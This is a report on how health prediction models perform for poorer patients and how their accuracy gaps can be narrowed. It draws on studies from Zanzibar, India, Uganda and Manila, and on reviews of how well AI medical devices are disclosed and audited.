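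The best target depends on the kind of help. Premium subsidies are for people who can't pay, so they should be based on poverty, preferably measured by consumption. A new clinic does the most good where many people live far from care, which is closer to what the Ethiopian tool measures. Home visits to prevent infant deaths should go to the families at highest risk. A ministry that used one poverty map for all three would misdirect some of the help even if the map were accurate.

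### Predicting home births in Zanzibar

A model could help community health workers choose whom to visit if it were accurate for the women most in need. Fredriksson, Fulcher and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for maternal health*, built one for a programme in Zanzibar, Tanzania, in which health workers with a phone app visited pregnant women and encouraged them to give birth in a clinic or hospital. Home births are riskier because help is far away if something goes wrong. Of 38,787 women in the programme's records, 23.5% gave birth at home.

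The model had to predict where a woman would give birth from what the health worker knew at the first visit. The strongest predictor was where she had last given birth, followed by how often other women with the same health worker, or in the same area, had used a clinic. The researchers tried four kinds of model. Home births were the minority, which can make a weak model look accurate, so they also tried three ways of balancing the training data. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the model was less accurate for women who gave birth at home than for those who used a clinic.

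The table shows what three of the models would do for 1,000 women, 235 of whom give birth at home. All three learned from equal numbers of home and clinic births.

| Model | Home births caught | Home births missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 175 | 60 | 216 |
| Logistic regression | 168 | 67 | 199 |
| Neural network | 132 | 103 | 151 |

The neural network classified the largest share of women correctly, but it is the worst choice for this programme because a missed home birth could lead to a death, while a false alarm only means an extra visit by a health worker. Fredriksson and colleagues point out that a programme can change the threshold, so the models' weakness in detecting home births depends partly on that setting.

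The model's errors probably matter most for rural women. Earlier research cited in the paper found that women who live near a clinic are less likely to give birth at home, so the women a model misses will tend to live far from help. The study recorded each woman's district but does not report accuracy for urban and rural women separately. The model also relies on local habits, so a woman who plans a home birth in an area where nearly everyone uses the clinic will look safe, much as a poor division surrounded by richer ones does on a map.

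Missing records could make the problem worse. The researchers left out about 14% of the women who enrolled because they had no recorded place of birth. The researchers suspect that some of these women had travelled to a relative's home to give birth and that others did not want to admit to a home birth. Information on schooling and housing was missing for a third of the women in the study, partly because health workers collected it at a visit a week after the birth, which some women missed.

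The government adopted the programme nationwide in 2020, and the researchers planned to use the model there. Others have since built similar models, including one for East Africa described in *Machine-learning algorithm to predict home delivery after antenatal care visit* (Walle, Kebede and colleagues, 2025). The Zanzibar study tested only predictions, so it can't show whether flagging women would lead more of them to go to a clinic. Extra visits might persuade an undecided woman, but they would do little for one who wants to go and can't pay for the taxi.

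## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

The Zanzibar programme could miss fewer home births by lowering its model's threshold, but its health workers would then make more unnecessary visits. Most remedies for unequal accuracy involve a similar trade-off. Some change how a model learns or how it turns scores into decisions. Others change the data, how the tool reaches patients, or what its makers must disclose.

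The remedies an organisation can use depend on how much control it has over its model. According to *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, reweighting suits an organisation that can retrain its model, and building fairness limits into training suits one with more technical skill. If a vendor supplies a fixed model, the buyer can still change the threshold. Many American hospitals are in this position, because most of those with predictive models get them from their electronic records supplier.

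### Changing how the model learns

Reweighting leaves the training records as they are but changes how much each one counts. The weight of a record is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In an invented set of 1,000 records, 200 belong to poorer patients and 300 show an illness.

| Records | Number | Number if illness were equally common in both groups | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
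| Poorer, ill | 30 | 60 | 2.00 |
| Poorer, healthy | 170 | 140 | 0.82 |
| Richer, ill | 270 | 240 | 0.89 |
| Richer, healthy | 530 | 560 | 1.06 |

Counting each diagnosed patient from the poorer group twice in training makes the model less likely to treat poverty as a sign of good health. This helps if doctors missed half of the illness among poorer patients, although the patients they missed may differ from those they diagnosed. If poorer people really have the illness less often, the extra weight will make the model overstate their risk.

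*Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* reviews a study in which researchers weighted patients by race and by whether they had died, within each age band. Their model was more accurate and less racially biased than existing scores for predicting death. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study that predicted depression after childbirth among patients on Medicaid. Reweighting reduced the bias between Black and white patients more than leaving race out of the model did.

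Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The main model predicts illness, and a second model looks at its scores and tries to guess whether each patient is rich or poor. Training improves the second model's guesses while adjusting the main model to minimise

prediction error − λ × (second model's guessing error)

The number λ sets the weight given to hiding wealth relative to predicting illness. If developers want equalized odds, they also give the second model each patient's true outcome, so that it can exploit only differences between equally ill people. A large λ can reduce accuracy, because much of what predicts illness, such as schooling or rural residence, also reveals wealth.

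Exponentiated gradient reduction works towards the same goal by retraining the model many times. It raises the penalty wherever a gap between groups exceeds a limit and combines the resulting models.

### Changing what happens to the scores

Reject-option classification changes decisions only for patients whose scores fall in a band around the threshold, where predictions are least certain. If the threshold for offering help is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the method offers help to every poorer patient in the band and no richer one. This is the same as using a threshold of 0.4 for poorer patients and 0.6 for richer ones.

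Equalized-odds post-processing adjusts each group's decisions until sensitivity and specificity match. Using different thresholds is enough if the model ranks both groups equally well. Otherwise the method must make some decisions at random. Suppose a model with a specificity of 80% catches 85% of sick richer patients but only 70% of sick poorer ones. The method can match the two by ignoring the model for a random 23% of richer patients and flagging one in five of them by lottery. Sensitivity for richer patients then falls to 0.77 × 85% + 0.23 × 20% = 70%, while specificity stays at 80%. Of every 1,000 sick richer patients, 150 fewer are flagged for a follow-up test, and no poorer patient benefits.

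### What the corrections did in India

Lee and colleagues tried these and other methods on their models of underweight, overweight and large waists, and compared the results across castes and household spending groups.

| Method | Gaps between groups | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Reject-option classification | Narrower | Sometimes lower |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | Narrower | Sometimes lower |
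| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Narrower, especially in sensitivity | Much lower |
| Adversarial debiasing | Narrower, especially in sensitivity | Much lower |
| Reweighting | Little change | Little change |
| Disparate impact remover (makes the groups' input data look more alike) | Little change | Little change |
| A separate model for each group | Little change | Little change |

Reject-option classification and equalized-odds post-processing raised the results of the groups that had done worst and lowered those of the groups that had done best. In their abstract, Lee and colleagues credit only these two methods with reducing disparities, but in their results section they report that exponentiated gradient reduction and adversarial debiasing did so too. They show the effects in charts, so the size of each improvement is hard to judge. In their discussion, they recommend the disparate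 impact remover to policymakers, even though it barely changed their results.

Part of the performance lost with adversarial debiasing may be due to the type of model rather than the fairness correction. The researchers used a neural network for this method, while most of the other methods started from their best model, which was built from decision trees. Neural networks had performed worse than tree models on these data before any correction.

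Reweighting did little because the five spending groups were almost equal in size, so there was no shortage of poorer people's records to make up for. Separate models for each group also did little, though they would have helped if a shared model had fitted poorer people badly. Better predictions for poorer people therefore probably need different questions or measurements.

Published results from richer countries look more favourable. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, and 85% of them reported that their bias correction worked. None tested a correction in real clinical use. Researchers also tend to publish methods that succeed, so a clinic trying one of these methods probably has a lower than 85% chance of success. Twenty-nine of the studies used American data, and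 28 looked at race or ethnicity.

Narrowing the gaps can reduce a model's accuracy, by an amount that varies from case to case. Razzano cites a study of low-income Americans in which fairness constraints narrowed the gaps without much loss of overall accuracy. In *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, by contrast, sensitivity rose for every group while accuracy and specificity fell. The researchers required at least 70% sensitivity and 50% accuracy, and random guessing between two outcomes would also average 50% accuracy.

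### Is a worse model a fairer one?

Researchers call it levelling down when a correction closes a gap by making results worse for some groups and better for none, as the lottery did. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites critics who describe such corrections as "strictly egalitarian", because the corrections compare groups with one another and ignore how well each one does. It also cites studies of image and language models in which corrections lowered performance for advantaged groups without helping the others. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also objects on grounds of medical ethics, since doctors are expected to do what is best for patients and avoid harming them.

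These objections seem decisive against the lottery, because a sick person loses a diagnosis and a poorer patient is no better off. But when a clinic can afford only a fixed number of tests, moving some from richer to poorer patients makes the model worse for the richer group while helping sick people in the poorer group. Whether that is right depends on how many diagnoses each group gains or loses, and on how much extra weight a health service gives to people who already get less care. The original threshold was also a choice, perhaps made without checking whom it missed, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

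Some methods rule out avoidable harm by design. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation* describes one by Martinez and Bertran that seeks the smallest gap possible without needlessly reducing accuracy for any group. In another, by Ustun and others, each group gets its own model, which must serve it at least as well as a shared model or another group's model would. *Software Fairness Dilemma* examines a simpler method that corrects predictions only for the disadvantaged group. All of these methods protect richer patients from needless losses, but the gap will remain if the data contain too little information about poorer patients.

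### Thresholds for different groups

Developers who can't retrain a model can still set a separate decision threshold for each group. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* notes that this also works when privacy or security rules prevent them from accessing the training process.

The closest test for poorer patients comes from New York's safety-net hospitals, which serve many people on low incomes. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues examined one model for asthma and one for hospital readmission. For readmission, the widest gaps were between patients with different types of insurance, a common stand-in for poverty. The researchers counted a correction as successful if differences in sensitivity were below five percentage points, accuracy fell by less than 10%, and the number of alerts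 changed by less than 20%. Adjusting each group's threshold met all three conditions, but reject-option classification did not. One likely reason is that reject-option classification applies the same band to every group, while threshold adjustment can move each group by a different amount.

Adjusting a model's thresholds does not always close a gap. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a model for detecting opioid misuse whose developers tried separate thresholds for each race and then recalibrated its scores. These steps removed only part of the inequity in referrals for treatment.

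A Ugandan study, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, used separate thresholds to find more tuberculosis with the same number of laboratory tests. Researchers screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines and the qXR software. For each of four groups, they estimated the score at which 2% of people would have a positive laboratory test, or one case per 50 tests. It was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. Tuberculosis was four times as common in men as in women, and older people more often had lung damage from other causes, so a high score was weaker evidence of tuberculosis in an older woman.

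At the same specificity of 96.1%, the four thresholds together caught 76.9% of tuberculosis cases, while a single threshold of 0.65 caught 75.0% (p = 0.046). That is 19 more people for every 1,000 with tuberculosis, with no more false alarms. When the researchers used a 1% chance of a positive test instead, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. Separate thresholds by age alone did not reliably help. The team did not test people with scores below 0.1, so all the sensitivities depend on an assumption that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis.

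Finding more cases overall can widen the gap between groups. The study's counts of positive tests by sex and score allow a rough check. Its thresholds based on sex alone were 0.52 for men and 0.81 for women, rounded to 0.5 and 0.8 in the table below. The table covers people with a valid test and a score of at least 0.1.

| Rule | Tests | Cases found | Men's cases caught | Women's cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
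| 0.6 for everyone | 2,209 | 315 | 241 of 289 (83%) | 74 of 93 (80%) |
| 0.5 for men, 0.8 for women | 2,130 | 320 | 250 of 289 (87%) | 70 of 93 (75%) |

Separate thresholds find five more cases with 79 fewer tests, but the gap in sensitivity between men and women grows from about 4 percentage points to 11. The gap widens because the thresholds equalise the chance that a borderline patient is ill, which favours the group with more disease.

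For tuberculosis, the same approach would tend to help poorer people, because the disease is concentrated among them and so their threshold would fall. For a condition that is more common among richer people, as overweight is in India, it would do the reverse. The Ugandan researchers did not try thresholds by wealth or residence. A health worker can see a patient's age and sex but would have to ask several questions to judge wealth.

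### Setting one threshold from local data

A programme can avoid those questions by setting one threshold for a whole neighbourhood. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, did this in Tondo, a district of Manila where a third of the 654,000 residents live in extreme poverty. Its staff took an X-ray truck around the district and scored the X-rays from 0 to 100 with CAD4TB software. WHO recommends calibrating such software locally, but its published method requires a full research study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way.

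1. The team ran the software on 641 X-rays from before its introduction. Radiologists had sent 224 of those people (35%) for a laboratory test, and the 224th-highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have sent as many.
2. They started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.
3. They worked out the most tests the laboratory could handle. The truck screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples, so no more than about 35% could go for testing.
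4. After two weeks the software was sending 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28.
5. Eight months later, they found that only 1.5% of people scoring 28 to 31 had tested positive, and raised it to 32.

The results from the months at 28 let the team compare other thresholds.

| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed, of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 0 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
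| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 (manufacturer's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | 88 |

The manufacturer's threshold would have missed 26% of these cases. (The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, but that is the loss from raising the threshold from 50 to 60.) Lowering the threshold from 60 to 32 takes 1,177 more tests and finds 81 more people, or about 15 tests for each. Lowering it further, from 32 to 28, takes 57 tests for each extra person found, which might still be worthwhile for a programme with a larger laboratory budget.

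The 340 cases don't include any among people who scored below 28 and had no symptoms, because nobody tested them, so every threshold missed somewhat more cases than the table shows. Carnimeo and colleagues had no reliable data on HIV and did not test separate thresholds for different groups. A threshold that suits Tondo as a whole could still work badly for its older residents or for people who have had tuberculosis before.

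Staff accepted the software more readily once they could see the data and change the threshold. Some still disagreed with its results on particular X-rays, and one was glad that a radiologist could overrule them. A village clinic without a radiologist would not have that safeguard.

### Training on a few local cases

Changing a model's threshold can't improve its ranking, and a new programme rarely has enough local records to train its own model. To reduce the number of records a country needs, Fahim and Karim hid 70% of the answers in each child's survey record and trained a neural network to fill them in. The network learned which answers go together, such as a mother's schooling and books at home, without using any data on how the children were developing. They then trained it further on a small number of children whose development was known, and compared it with an ordinary model trained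 only on those children.

| Children in the final training step | AUC, pre-trained model | AUC, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.652 | 0.608 |
| 100 | 0.683 | 0.635 |
| 200 | 0.705 | 0.675 |
| 500 | 0.734 | 0.719 |

The pre-trained model helps most when data are scarcest. With all the data, the ordinary model did better, with an AUC of 0.814 against 0.799. An AUC of 0.65 is still weak, and ten times as many children raise it by only 0.08. The children in the final step came from one country and the test used other countries in the same region, so the result doesn't show exactly what a programme would gain from using data on 50 of its own children.

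Brima and colleagues found a similar pattern for anaemia with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which is a general model already trained on many tables of data. It reads the local examples alongside each new case and predicts without retraining. With fewer than about 200 local children, it had higher AUCs than the three ordinary models. In countries such as Malawi and The Gambia, its lead over logistic regression was about 0.10 to 0.15 at the smallest sample sizes. The lead shrank as local data accumulated. TabPFN's predicted risks were also the best calibrated, differing from observed frequencies by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 to 6.9 for the other models. Brima and colleagues ran it on a graphics processor, which a district health office may not have, while their tree models trained within minutes.

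Both methods help countries that lack data, but not necessarily the poorest families in those countries. Fahim and Karim chose their model's settings partly to raise its AUC in whichever country it performed worst, but this does not directly help the households it serves worst within a country. Their model's gap between the richest and poorest fifths in Nigeria was still wide. They write that pre-training reduces such gaps without removing them, but they give no results by wealth for a model without pre-training, so the reduction is unproven. Recalibrating the model for each wealth fifth, as they advise, could correct the predicted risks but would not improve the ranking of children within a fifth.

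Fifty children are also far too few to detect a gap between rich and poor. About ten would come from the poorest fifth, and if half were on track, the AUC for that fifth would have a margin of error of about ±0.34. Detecting an AUC difference of 0.10 between the richest and poorest fifths would take roughly 190 children in each, or 950 in all. A ministry could therefore adapt a model with a small pilot but would need a survey about 20 times as large to check whether the model was fair.

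### Getting the tool to people

Better models and thresholds don't help patients who never get access to the tool. The Ugandan and Manila programmes both took X-rays to people instead of waiting for them at a hospital. The Ugandan team put tents in markets, transport hubs and villages, and visited nearby homes when too few people came. Of those it asked for a sputum sample, 90% gave one. In Manila, laboratory capacity limited the programme more than the software did, so the charity bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them.

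Neither study reports attendance by household wealth, so they can't show whether the poorest residents used the service as much as their neighbours. To find out, researchers would have to visit a random sample of homes, because a count of visitors leaves out the people who stayed away. They would ask the usual questions about possessions to measure wealth and record who had gone for screening. About 350 people in each wealth fifth would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% uptake among the poorest and 40% among the richest.

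Cheaper phones can also widen access, and South Africa's removal of its 9% duty on phones below R2,500 gives a rough idea of the cost. The duty was worth at most R225 a phone, so removing it lost the government up to R56 million a month on the 250,000 entry-level phones already being sold monthly. Monthly sales then rose by about 210,000. Each extra phone cost the government no more than about R270 if the tax cut caused the whole rise, or about R540 if it caused half. Some of that money went to people who would have bought a phone anyway, and it is unknown how many of the new owners were poor.

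When a health worker uses the tool, patients do not need to own a phone or read well. The software cost a few US cents or less per use in the Kenyan and Rwandan studies. Most of the expense is the worker's time, supervision, and treatment for the patient. Even cheap software is poor value if its advice changes little, as doctors judged to be the case in the Nigerian clinics.

Adding local languages to a health service does not help every poor community equally. Speech software makes far more mistakes in Fulani than in Kinyarwanda, so a service that starts with the languages the software handles best could reach Kinyarwanda-speaking villages years before Fulani-speaking herders, even if both are equally poor. Closing that gap would require new recordings of the people left out, including how they talk about illness.

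### What developers have to disclose

Few buyers of medical AI can find out how well it works for poorer patients. In *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market between 1995 and 2023. They found that 99.1% of the summaries had no socio-economic data.

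| Information in the public summary | Devices, of 692 |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic data on the people tested or intended users | 6 |
| Their race or ethnicity | 25 |
| Their age | 134 |
| Number of people in the test | 257 |
| A plan for a forward-looking study after approval | 62 |

Some companies may have results by patient group that they left out of their summaries, and disclosing these would cost them little. But most clinics do not record income, so other companies would have to collect new data. The number of people tested matters almost as much as the results by group, because without it a hospital can't tell whether a ten-point gap between insured and uninsured patients reflects a fault in the model or chance in a small sample.

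The FDA recognised the risk of bias in AI devices in a 2021 action plan. American anti-discrimination law gives companies little reason to look at poverty in particular. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, described by Gadhoumi and colleagues, bans discrimination in health care by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, but not by income.

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI. Ninety per cent compared demographic groups such as sexes or races, 19% used any socio-economic measure, 8% used insurance, and 7% used income. The researchers also asked patients, doctors and developers which people three tools at Stanford's hospitals might harm more than others. The answers pointed to eleven groups, most of them defined by social circumstances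 or illness. A developer could do the same with a few dozen interviews, though interviews at one wealthy American hospital would be a poor guide to a Kenyan district.

Outside checks on AI systems are rare where health systems are poorest. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that Eticas found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa. The definition used excludes journalism, so it leaves out the investigation of Kenya's insurance formula, although that investigation covered much of what an audit would.

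The African Union adopted an AI strategy for its 55 member states in 2024. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that governance plans of this kind don't reach systems already in use, and that nobody in these regions has both the duty and the money to check them. They want development banks and charities, which pay for many of the systems, to require an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Eticas, Galdon Clavell's auditing firm, would gain work from such a rule. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, of which less than 0.5% (under about $21 million) is for oversight and governance.

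Evaluations also do patients little good unless they are published. Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk of harm, and found that it mostly detected poverty. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody has released it.
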